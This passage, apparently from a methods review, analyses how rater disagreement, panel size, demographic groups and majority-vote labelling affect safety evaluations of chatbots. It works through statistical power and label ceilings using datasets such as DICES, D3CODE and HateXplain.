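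These limits matter most for estimating an average harm rate. Dense ratings of selected items work well for studying how opinion splits on those items, or for comparing how well two safety filters handle difficult cases. Measuring how common disagreement is requires a random sample of real use, but not dozens of ratings per item. An evaluator could collect two ratings on each of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, using a different pair of people for each reply, and estimate a 10% rate of disagreement between raters to within about two percentage points.

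## Detecting differences between groups of raters

In DICES-350, 22 Latinx raters gave 7,700 overall ratings, and 25 White raters gave 8,750. Even this many ratings may not reveal a slight difference between the groups, because each person brings the same strictness to all 350 conversations. The comparison is therefore mainly between 22 people and 25 people.

Suppose two groups of 22 people judge the same 350 replies, and a third of all ratings are "unsafe". An evaluator who treats the ratings as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.8 percentage points for the gap between the groups. If raters within a group differ in their rate of "unsafe" answers with a standard deviation of 0.15, the true standard error is 4.6 points. The evaluator would then find a significant difference between two groups with identical views about 74% of the time.

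### How many raters each group needs

Psychologists often face a similar problem. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a study in which people respond to faces from two ethnic categories, and the researcher wants conclusions that hold for other people and other faces. In a safety test, people rate replies instead of faces, and the raters are divided into groups rather than the replies.

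Suppose each group has n raters, each rater judges m replies, and the test contains N different replies, which both groups judge equally often. The variance of the gap between the groups' average ratings is

2σ²(r)/n + 2σ²(ir,e)/(nm) + σ²(gi)/N.

As before, σ²(r) is the variance in strictness, here within a group, and σ²(ir,e) is the residual variance. σ²(gi) measures how much the gap between groups varies from reply to reply. Extra replies shrink the second and third terms, but only extra raters shrink the first.

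For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. It takes 1.96 standard errors to reach significance, and another 0.84 for 80% of studies to get that far. With unlimited replies, only the first term remains, so

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²(r) / gap².

With a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.10 (ten percentage points) takes about 36 raters per group. With 22 per group, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.13.

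The next table adds the second term, using the residual variance of 0.15 from the earlier invented pilot. It assumes the ten-point gap is the same on every reply.

| Replies each rater judges | Raters per group | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 | 542 |
| 10 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 20 | 48 | 1,920 |
| 100 | 38 | 7,600 |
| Unlimited | 36 | – |

542 people who judge one reply each give the same statistical power as 76 people who judge 100 each, with a fourteenth of the ratings. Recruiting and training 542 people may cost more than the reduction in ratings saves, so 10 to 20 replies per rater looks like a reasonable compromise. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* likewise recommends that teams with limited money consider giving each rater fewer items and recruiting more raters per item.

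The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, and two models fitted to DICES suggest it is too low. The rater variation in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* converts to a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 in the rate of "unsafe" answers. A model in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) implies about 0.26. That model covers 306 conversations from DICES-990, leaves out "unsure" ratings and pools raters from the US and India, so part of its variation is between countries.

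| Standard deviation within a group | Raters per group for a 10-point gap | Raters per group for a 5-point gap | Gap that 22 per group can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (assumed) | 36 | 142 | 13 points |
| 0.18 | 51 | 204 | 15 points |
| 0.26 | 107 | 425 | 22 points |

Using very few replies also limits a test's power. If the gap varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.10, a test with five replies has at most about 60% power to detect an average gap of 0.10, however many raters it uses. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers who repeat an experiment should draw new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants.

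### Strict about everything, or only about some replies

One group of raters can be stricter than another overall, or it can object to particular replies that the other accepts. The figure of 36 raters applies to overall strictness, which is measured from each person's ratings of many replies. On a single reply, each person gives only one yes-or-no answer, so when opinion is near an even split, detecting a 10-percentage-point gap takes about 390 raters per group and detecting a 30-point gap takes about 43.

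The DICES conversation about lynching had a gap of this size. The user mentions going to look for a lynching tree, and the chatbot answers cheerfully. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the history of lynching in the US is a good reason to expect the difference. But a researcher who searched all 350 conversations for such gaps could find as many as 17 by chance. A *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 350 tests, detecting a 30-point gap takes about 118 raters per group instead of 43.

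Testing a topic chosen in advance is much easier. Suppose an evaluator suspects that one group is especially cautious about medical advice. For each rater, the evaluator can subtract the rate of "unsafe" answers on other replies from the rate on medical ones, which removes the effect of that rater's general strictness. If this difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group, 16 raters per group can detect a 10-point gap between the groups' averages, given plenty of replies of both kinds.

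An evaluator can also test whether the groups differ on *some* replies without identifying which ones. With 22 raters per group and a residual variance of 0.15, chance alone gives the gaps on individual replies a standard deviation of 11.7 points. If the real gaps have a standard deviation of five points, the total rises to 12.7. A five-point gap on any one reply would be too small to detect, but with 350 replies the increase in the standard deviation is detectable about 75% of the time, provided the residuals are independent between replies.

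### Race, gender and small cells

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* analyses 252 raters and 1,340 conversations from both parts of DICES with a *Bayesian multilevel model*. The model gives each rating a hidden score for perceived harm:

score = conversation effect + rater effect + demographic effects + noise.

Scores above an upper threshold become "unsafe", scores below a lower one become "safe", and those in between become "unsure". The rater effect keeps one strict person's 350 ratings from counting as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The full version of the model also includes *interactions*, which let the effects of gender, age and education differ by race.

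The clearest interaction involved East Asian women. If a typical White man had a 30% chance of calling a conversation from the first phase of data collection unsafe, the estimates imply a chance of about 39% for a White woman, 25% for an East Asian man and 12% for an East Asian woman. Women were therefore stricter than men among White raters but more lenient among East Asian raters. The interaction estimate is very uncertain, however. With the other estimates held fixed, its 95% interval corresponds to a chance of between 3% and 31% for the East Asian woman.

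The paper also describes South Asian women as more likely to report harm, but the interval for that interaction includes zero. Of the 28 terms in this model that combine race with gender, age or education, only the one for East Asian women has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Chance alone would produce one or two such intervals. A second model, limited to conversations with expert severity ratings, gives a similar result for East Asian women, but it reuses much of the same data.

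Only ten raters were Indigenous. The paper calls it "staggering" that those with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7, so the data are compatible with no effect. The paper is also inconsistent about age. One passage says older raters reported more harm, and another says they reported less. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of DICES-990, the oldest group reported more.

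Detecting an interaction takes many more raters than comparing two groups because an interaction involves at least four cells, each with its own sampling error. If the standard deviation within each cell is 0.15, detecting a ten-point difference between two gender gaps takes 71 raters per cell, or 284 in all, compared with 72 in all for a comparison of two groups. The filtered DICES-350 panel has 9 White men, 16 White women, 12 Asian men and 9 Asian women, which is enough to detect an interaction of about 25 points.

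A model can make estimates for small demographic cells more stable by treating the cells as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the true cell averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 and raters within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate for a cell of nine people should move halfway to the overall average. The DICES model does this for individual raters and conversations, but not for demographic cells, where its assumptions allow very large effects.

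### Agreement within and between groups

*GRASP* defines a *group association index*, which divides Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of raters within a group by a matching figure for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside. An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. In DICES-350, white men had an alpha of 0.218 within the group and a matching figure of 0.173 with outsiders, for an index of 1.26. Asian women had 0.073 and 0.134, for an index of 0.54, so knowing that a rater is an Asian woman does little to predict which conversations she will call unsafe.

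A group's strictness affects its index, even though the index doesn't measure strictness directly. Suppose two groups rank replies identically, but one calls 30% of them unsafe and the other 40%. Their indices would be about 1.10 and 0.96, which makes the more lenient group look more cohesive. This probably explains part of the result for White men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole panel. By the same arithmetic, that leniency alone would give an index of roughly 1.12. Evaluators should therefore report each group's average rate of "unsafe" ratings alongside the index.

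*GRASP* tests for significance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and recalculating the index. If real groups are no more distinctive than random ones, many shuffles will produce values as extreme as the original. This is a sound way to handle repeated ratings, although it tests only the replies in the dataset. The published formula counts extreme values only on the side where the observed result falls, so a threshold of 0.05 gives false alarms 10% of the time instead of 5%.

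The study tested 20 overlapping groups on DICES-350, so about two should pass that threshold by chance, and six passed. To limit the expected share of false findings among those reported, the study then applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which sorts the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smallest ones. Only the index for White men, a group of nine raters, remained significant. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would raise the number of raters needed to detect a ten-point gap in strictness from 36 per group to 68.

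*GRASP* also ranks demographic characteristics by the highest index among their groups, to help teams decide whom to recruit. This favours characteristics with many small groups, whose indices vary more by chance. In D3code, for example, raters who identified as neither men nor women had an index of 2.17. Only 41 of the 4,309 raters were in this group, and raters were split across batches of about 35 comments. If assignment was random, only about six pairs from this group would have rated the same batch.

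### Offensiveness across 21 countries

To build the *D3CODE* dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 500 people from each of eight world regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 35 English-language comments on a five-point scale and completed five attention checks. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Participants also answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity.

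The dataset has hundreds of people per region, which gives it ample statistical power to compare average strictness. Saakyan and colleagues later fitted a model to it and found that raters in what they call the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher than raters in English-speaking countries, while raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. Given the variation they estimated between raters, a study like this needs about 78 people per group to detect a gap of 0.30.

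The dataset is much weaker for comparing regions on individual comments. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement between regions by taking the majority vote in each region and calculating the standard deviation of the eight votes. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups, higher than for other comments. But if raters in every region were evenly split on a comment, each majority vote would be close to random, and the standard deviation would average about 0.46. The higher figure could therefore mean that comments about social groups divide people within every region, rather than that regions disagree about them.

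Language complicates the comparison too. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Davani and colleagues removed these answers. Some raters elsewhere may have guessed at comments that a more fluent reader would have admitted not understanding.

### How much do culture and demographics explain?

Saakyan and colleagues searched for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and an indicator of their culture, such as country of birth, and found only eight. They used the World Values Survey to assign raters to cultural zones, then fitted multilevel models with and without these zones. The table shows how much of the variance between raters each set of characteristics explained.

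| Dataset | What people judged | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone, after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% | None |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| D3code | Offensive comments | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
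| CREHate | Toxic posts | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Demographics and culture each explained about 5% on average. Culture significantly improved predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, which is good evidence that it matters. It contributed an average of 4.6% after demographics, or 2.7% without the CulturalFrames dataset. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between the images could look like differences between cultures.

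The DICES-990 result also shows that collecting many ratings helps little when they come from few people. The odds that a rater called a conversation unsafe were 2.9 times as high in India as in the US. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.4 to 5.8, because the 15,000 ratings came from only 119 people.

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one cultural group would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and more focused on survival or self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that a majority in one quadrant would call it unsafe while majorities in the others would not, and flagged the item if that probability exceeded 0.5. The rule flagged roughly 10% of items in most datasets.

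Much of that 10% could be due to chance. Suppose two quadrants hold the same mix of opinions and have five raters each. If opinion is evenly divided in both, the rule flags the item about 30% of the time. If only 20% of people in each quadrant consider the item unsafe, the rule still flags it 9% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the average share of flagged items to 0.4%, but with two groups of five, an item is then flagged only if everyone in one group calls it unsafe and everyone in the other calls it safe. The true share of culturally sensitive items could be well above 0.4% or well below 10%, and narrowing the range would take many more raters per quadrant.

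### The objection that demographics explain little

Saakyan and colleagues argue that demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity can still be a useful proxy when recruiting raters, even if they explain only about 5% of the variance between raters. They acknowledge earlier research in which individual behaviour or moral values predicted safety ratings better, but say that such information is costly to collect at scale.

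A gap between groups can matter even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 10 percentage points in how often they rate replies "unsafe". If raters within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, group membership explains 10% of the variance between raters. If the standard deviation is 26 points, it explains less than 4%. It explains about 1% of all variation in single ratings, which also includes error and differences between replies. Yet a 10-point gap can mean that 45% of one group and 55% of the other rate a reply "unsafe", which reverses the majority label.

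Someone's age or ethnicity is a poor guide to how that person will rate a reply, and a few people can't represent a whole group. If strictness has a standard deviation of 0.15 between individuals, the average strictness of five people has a standard error of nearly 0.07. A panel with one or two raters from each of 30 demographic cells may include a wide range of opinion, but it has too few raters per cell to estimate the typical opinion in any of them.

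Researchers can group raters by their values instead of by region, but this isn't always better. Davani and colleagues used the moral questionnaire to sort their raters into six clusters. One cluster had a group association index of 1.46, higher than any region's, but four others were between 0.97 and 1.05, and the sixth was 0.75. Six of the eight regions were at 1.15 or higher, making them more distinctive than those five clusters.

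## When one label per item misleads

Comparing groups of raters requires individual ratings, but many safety benchmarks reduce these to one label per item. How much this misleads depends on what evaluators use the label for and how much people agree about the items.

### How recent benchmarks get their labels

In many recent benchmarks, people rate only a sample of the items. For *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five language models labelled safety queries and responses in 13 language settings, and only items on which at least four models agreed were kept. People then checked 1,040 of the roughly 51,000 resulting items. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), safety experts checked the labels of 440 of the more than one million prompts generated from templates. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues,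 2026), model judges decided whether chatbots had refused harmful requests written in a mixture of languages, and two people then checked 185 responses.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, also rely on small samples or few raters. Examples include *AURA-Eval* (2026) on agents' awareness of risk, *ATBench* (2026) on records of whole tasks, *AgentBoundary* (2026) on agents that use software tools, and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) on agents that operate phones.

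The table compares these tests with DIVE, the 2025 image dataset with many ratings per item. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Test | Who rated | Human ratings per item | What happened to disagreements | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Online workers | 10 on each of 1,040 | Majority vote, for responses | 81.6% of ratings match the label |
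| Neuwinger and colleagues | Safety experts | 1 or 2 on each of 440 | Left unresolved | 78% of ratings endorse the label |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two people | 2 on each of 185 | Authors decided | Kappa 0.95 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Six people | 3 on each of 251 | Reviewers decided | Alpha 0.74 |
| *ATBench* | Three graduate students | 3 on each of 50 | Compared with an existing label | 85% match on type of harm |
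| *AgentBoundary* | Five people | 1 on most of 2,787, 4 on 100 | Used to measure agreement | Share of identical answers |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Two industry professionals | 2 on each of 198 | A third expert decided | Kappa between 0.69 and 0.85 |
| DIVE | 637 people | About 32 on each of 1,000 | Kept as separate ratings | Alpha 0.24 |

A benchmark can have a respectable agreement figure and still contain many split votes. In *AURA-Eval*, the three raters were unanimous on 165 of the 243 items kept in the benchmark. Two of the three agreed on 67 items, and 11 were tied, but all 243 received one final label.

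Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the two people who checked the English labels gave the same answer on 39 of 40 items, yet their kappa was 0. One of them had endorsed every label, so their observed agreement was equal to the agreement expected by chance, which makes kappa 0. The Ukrainian pair also had a kappa of 0, although they agreed on only 27 of 40 items. Publishing the percentage agreement beside kappa prevents this confusion.

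Older, widely used datasets also have few ratings per item. HateXplain has three per post, and Jigsaw's toxicity data has four to ten per comment. Oesterling and colleagues had several language models relabel part of BeaverTails, a popular set of questions and answers for safety training. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the sample. From this they estimate that a different group of human raters might change 3,000 to 6,000 of the labels. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate of disagreement between models to people, and because a vote among several raters is more stable than one rater's answer.

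Some developers remove contested items. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which cites that review, 94% of them disclosed uncertainty about labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. Under the curve fitted earlier to DICES, requiring at least four of five human raters to agree would discard a third of the conversations.

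The five benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* had different views of low agreement. One described using repeated training sessions and group discussions to bring mental-health experts closer to agreement. Another expected disagreement because they saw safety as subjective. Discussion can correct misread instructions, but agreement measured afterwards doesn't show how much the experts would have differed on their own.

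### Two raters and a narrow question

Two raters can be enough if the question is narrow. Zhou and colleagues had two raters judge whether each response declined the request, deflected it or replaced the requested content with a safety warning. The raters agreed on 183 of 185 responses, so a third rater could only have broken the tie on the other two. When asked whether a response gave practical help with the harmful request, the raters agreed on 182 of the 183 responses for which both gave a definite answer.

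This is agreement about a rubric, not about harm in general. Two people judging whether the ginger tea reply is a refusal would both say it is not, but their answers would not show the 60/40 split over whether the reply is safe.

Even a precise rule doesn't guarantee agreement. Zhao and colleagues also gave raters a specific rule and asked only whether an item broke it. Ratings matched the label 88% of the time on the simplest queries but 73% on responses, which the researchers had placed close to the limits of the rules. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a test of systems that handle both text and images, raters' average kappa was 0.85 on harm that depends on context but 0.63 on malicious image edits, where they had to infer the purpose of a subtle change. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), another image benchmark, people were less likely to confirm the intended order of two items with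 adjacent risk levels.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In an audit for *AgentBoundary*, raters gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's actions but 49.6% for its helpfulness. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement separately for each question instead of relying on one figure for the whole benchmark.

### How voting raises reported agreement

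Taking a majority vote can raise an agreement figure without any change in the underlying ratings. Zhao and colleagues checked 260 responses, each rated by ten people, and 72.6% of the 2,600 ratings matched the benchmark's label. The majority vote matched the label on 82.7% of the responses, even with ties counted as failures.

A majority of raters matched the label on 215 responses. On the other 45, raters were tied or mostly opposed to the label, so at most half of those ratings can have matched it. Together, the two figures imply that even on the 215 responses, between 12% and 23% of ratings went against the label.

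The disagreement was also uneven across responses. If each rating had a 72.6% chance of matching, independent of the others, a majority of ten would have matched about 89% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some responses drew opposition from many raters. Adding raters would not remove that opposition, which could reflect a confusing response, a mistaken label or a real difference of opinion.

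### Three harm rates from the same opinions

Suppose 30% of people would call each of a chatbot's replies unsafe, and raters are chosen at random and make no errors. The reported harm rate then depends on how the evaluator combines the ratings.

| Ratings per reply | Average share of "unsafe" ratings | Replies with an "unsafe" majority | Replies with at least one "unsafe" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
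| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 9 | 30% | 10% | 96% |
| 25 | 30% | 2% | Over 99.9% |

The 30% average is how often people object to the replies. Majority labels from a very large panel would give a rate of almost zero, which is the share of replies that most people would call unsafe.

The usual panels of three or five raters measure neither. Their figures of 22% and 16% depend partly on panel size, so two laboratories could report different harm rates for the same chatbot because one hired more raters per reply. Counting every reply that any rater objects to has the same problem, because the rate climbs towards 100% as the panel grows.

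The choice can also change which chatbot looks safer. Suppose raters all agree that 10% of a second chatbot's replies are unsafe and the other 90% are safe. Its harm rate is 10% however many people rate each reply. With single ratings, it looks much safer than the first chatbot, at 10% against 30%. With majority labels from nine raters, the two look about equally safe, and with larger panels the first looks safer.

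Both rankings are valid. Users will find the second chatbot's replies objectionable less often, but the first chatbot gives fewer replies that almost anyone would recognize as dangerous. An evaluator needs the individual ratings to calculate both rates.

### A ceiling on accuracy

If 60% of people call a reply unsafe, a filter that must answer yes or no can match at most 60% of judgments. Under the DICES curve, an average of 75% of people share the majority view across conversations, so a filter that always predicted that view would still contradict a quarter of individual judgments.

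This limit doesn't show up in a benchmark of majority labels. Labels from larger panels are more stable, so the same filter would score 92% with 25 raters per item, even though 25% of people would still disagree with it.

Gordon and colleagues measured such ceilings in 2021 with a method they call the *disagreement deconvolution*, which aims to remove rater error while keeping real disagreement.

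1. Estimate the error rate for groups of items with similar levels of disagreement, from repeat ratings if there are any.
2. Correct the split on each item for those errors. With an error rate of 17.6%, a 60/40 split becomes about 65/35.
3. Draw about ten labels for each item from the corrected split.
4. Score the classifier against all of these labels instead of one majority label.

They applied the method to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label, which gets a perfect score on an ordinary test. For toxicity they used *ROC AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

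| Task | Ordinary test | Against individual ratings | After correction for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles (accuracy) | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words (accuracy) | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

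A real toxicity classifier fell from 0.97 on the ordinary test to 0.73 after the correction. The perfect classifier's recall on this task was 0.49, so just over half of individual "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority considered acceptable. A company that acts only on majority labels would overlook those opinions.

The exact ceilings are uncertain. For toxicity, a second way of estimating errors, based on patterns across raters, gave 0.81 instead of 0.73. The credibility result relies on that second way and on only 50 articles. When Gordon and colleagues checked the method against comments that the same people had rated at least three times, it removed only about 27% of the accuracy gap between ordinary labels and those people's usual answers.

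The ROC AUC of 0.73 is also not a strict upper limit. The imaginary classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, but a filter that outputs probabilities could score higher by ranking a comment that 45% of people call toxic above one that 5% do. This exception doesn't apply to the accuracy ceiling for a single decision.

### Rankings on contested items

Newer results from HateXplain show how an average score can hide opposite results on easy and contested items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares three classifiers, all scored against majority labels. The first learned from majority labels, and the second learned from the split of ratings on each post. The third learned to predict each of 106 raters' ratings separately and averaged the predictions.

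| What the classifier learned from | All posts | Unanimous posts | Contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Split of ratings | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Individual raters | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% |

The classifier trained on individual raters did best on unanimous posts and worst on contested ones, but its overall score was almost the same as the others'. A team choosing a filter by that score would have no reason to notice these differences.

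The low accuracy on contested posts may come from the labels rather than the classifiers. Suppose a post has two plausible labels, and a share p of the population favours the more popular one. If three raters split two to one, the chance that their majority matches the population's is exactly p. If opinion were divided 60/40, even an ideal classifier that always picked the more popular label would score only 60% on such posts. A score of 58% could be close to the best possible, and the small differences between classifiers could partly reflect which label happened to win each vote.

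Majority labels also penalize a model for agreeing with a minority of raters. On contested posts, about 29% of the first classifier's predictions matched a rater who had been outvoted. The test counted all of these predictions as errors, and they made up roughly two thirds of the classifier's errors on those posts. Some of the outvoted ratings were probably mistakes, but three ratings per post are too few to tell which.

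The same problem affects tests of over-refusal. The safety experts Neuwinger and colleagues consulted endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. In 19% of their judgments on benign items, they would have chosen "harmful" instead, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful. A chatbot that refuses such a request is penalized for over-refusal, although some experts would have supported the refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may overstate over-refusal for this reason.

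Treating contested replies as equal to clear ones can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose a benchmark has 800 replies on which everyone agrees and 200 on which people split 60/40. Filter A misclassifies 24 of the clear replies and matches the majority on all the contested ones. Filter B classifies every clear reply correctly but matches the majority on only half of the contested ones.

Filter A matches 97.6% of majority labels and filter B matches 90%, but B agrees with slightly more individual judgments, 90% to A's 89.6%. When people split 60/40 on a reply, matching the minority instead of the majority lowers agreement by only 20 percentage points. B's 100 errors on contested replies therefore lose as much agreement as 20 errors on clear replies would, and A made 24 of those. A's 24 errors could include instructions for making a bomb, so A may be the worse filter to deploy despite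 its higher benchmark score.

One response is to decide explicitly whose opinions should count. Gordon and colleagues later developed *jury learning*, which predicts how different people would judge an item and lets a moderator choose the mix of people. In a test described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, moderators chose more diverse juries than the original pool of raters, and 14% of toxicity decisions changed. This shows that the choice of people behind a label affects a sizeable share of outcomes, though not that the new decisions were better.

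### False confidence near a pass mark

Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if its harm rate is below 5%. The test has 3,000 replies, each with a majority label from three raters, and 4% of the labels are "unsafe". The usual 95% confidence interval is 3.4% to 4.8%, so the chatbot seems to pass.

The same result could come from two very different chatbots. With the first, everyone objects to 4% of the replies and no one objects to the rest. With the second, 12% of people object to each reply, and a majority of three raters would also label about 4% of replies "unsafe". A user of the second chatbot would object to 12% of what they read, on average. Testing more replies would narrow the interval around 4% but wouldn't show which chatbot the company had.

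A filter trained on majority labels can also be overconfident about individual decisions. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the classifier trained on majority labels averaged 71% confidence when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive. The classifier trained on individual raters' labels averaged 50% confidence when it misclassified such posts. It was not more accurate, but a moderation team could have used its lower confidence to send those posts to a human reviewer.

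Pass marks also depend on who supplies the labels. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people checked 76 responses that an automated judge had labeled unsafe and 76 that it had labeled safe. They changed 7, 5 and 15 of the "unsafe" labels to "safe", and 1, 0 and 3 of the "safe" labels to "unsafe".

Suppose the judge flags 5% of another chatbot's replies, and the three people would change its labels at the same rates. Using only one person's labels would give a harm rate of 5.8%, 4.7% or 7.8%, so only the second person would pass the chatbot. The third person overturned the most "unsafe" labels but would report the highest harm rate, because 95% of the replies start out labeled "safe" and changing even a small share of them adds many "unsafe" labels. These projections are rough, since they depend on changes to at most three of the 76 safe responses. But an interval based only on the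 number of replies would leave out this source of uncertainty.

Changing the judge can affect comparisons between conditions less than it affects absolute rates. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, replacing one model judge with another raised the share of responses judged unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. The estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. A benchmark whose labels are too uncertain to show whether a model meets a 5% pass mark may still be good enough to compare two conditions.

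### When one label does no harm

One label per item loses little information when nearly everyone would give the same answer, as with the meanings of ambiguous words or the refusals in the audit. An evaluator can check for this agreement before building a benchmark by asking a second, randomly chosen person to rate a sample of the items.

For a yes-or-no question, let A be the share of items on which the two ratings agree. The ceiling on a single answer's agreement with individual raters then lies between

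A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If the two raters agree on 90% of items, the ceiling is between 90% and 95%. In the refusal audit, two raters agreed on 98.9% of items, so the ceiling is between 98.9% and 99.5% and one label is almost as informative as many. For DICES, the fitted curve implies that two raters agree 67% of the time, so the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. A sample of 200 items is enough to measure 90% agreement with a standard error of about two percentage points. Clear and borderline items still need separate checks, because many easy items can hide a few badly contested ones.

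Even when people disagree, one *rating* per item, each from a different random person, is still suitable for estimating an average harm rate. It is also suitable for ranking two filters if the conditions of Dorner and Hardt's theorem hold.

A single label is also appropriate when an organization has given someone the authority to decide. If a company's policy committee rules that its chatbot must recommend a doctor for any cough lasting three weeks, the ginger tea reply breaks the policy, however many people think it harmless. The label should then read "breaks the policy" rather than "unsafe", and its publishers should name the policy and version they used.

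## Expert panels and model judges as substitutes for a crowd

Once a policy committee has decided what a label means, testers usually have a few specialists or model judges apply the policy to thousands of replies. Both can be good at checking replies against a written standard, but neither measures how the public would divide. A small panel of specialists also has sampling error, just like a small panel of crowd workers.

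### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute practice session with the rating guide, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. These included the severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clear the chatbot was about its limits.

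The psychiatrists agreed poorly. Counting differences in strictness between psychiatrists as error, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating was 0.09 for boundaries, 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.30 for active listening, the highest of the eight categories. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability for severity to only 0.41.

The largest gap between two psychiatrists' average scores was 1.69 points, on boundaries, where one averaged 3.82 and another 2.13. The stricter one gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't measure rater error, but the interviews make carelessness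 an unlikely explanation for this gap.

Clearer instructions could remove much of the disagreement in the psychiatrists' judgments. Whether a reply mentions that the user is talking to an AI is a matter of fact, and the evaluator can decide in advance whether replies must mention it. The psychiatrists would still disagree about that policy, but they could all apply it in the same way.

The harm scores are harder to interpret because the paper's methods section makes 5 the best score on every quality, while its analysis treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries gave an average severity score of 4.73, which could mean the least harm of the three or the most. The least seems more likely, since otherwise this psychiatrist rated nearly every reply from four well-known models as severely harmful. If most replies were harmless, the low reliability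 for harm partly reflects how little the replies differed.

Jafari and colleagues emphasize that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. The average distance between a rating and the panel's mean was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. It was slightly higher for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations than for those about suicide. The difference between suicide and ADHD has a p-value of about 0.02, which overstates the evidence if the researchers picked those two out of ten categories after seeing the results. The psychiatrists also disagreed substantially about every topic, so disagreement was higher on suicide and self-harm, but only moderately.

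### Would more psychiatrists help?

A larger pool of raters would not resolve this disagreement among psychiatrists, as Jafari and colleagues argue, but it would give a much more stable average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average would reach a reliability of 0.8 with 18 psychiatrists for severity of harm and 42 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues also point out that the average might not match any one psychiatrist's view, but an evaluator who wants to know what the profession thinks on the whole could still use it.

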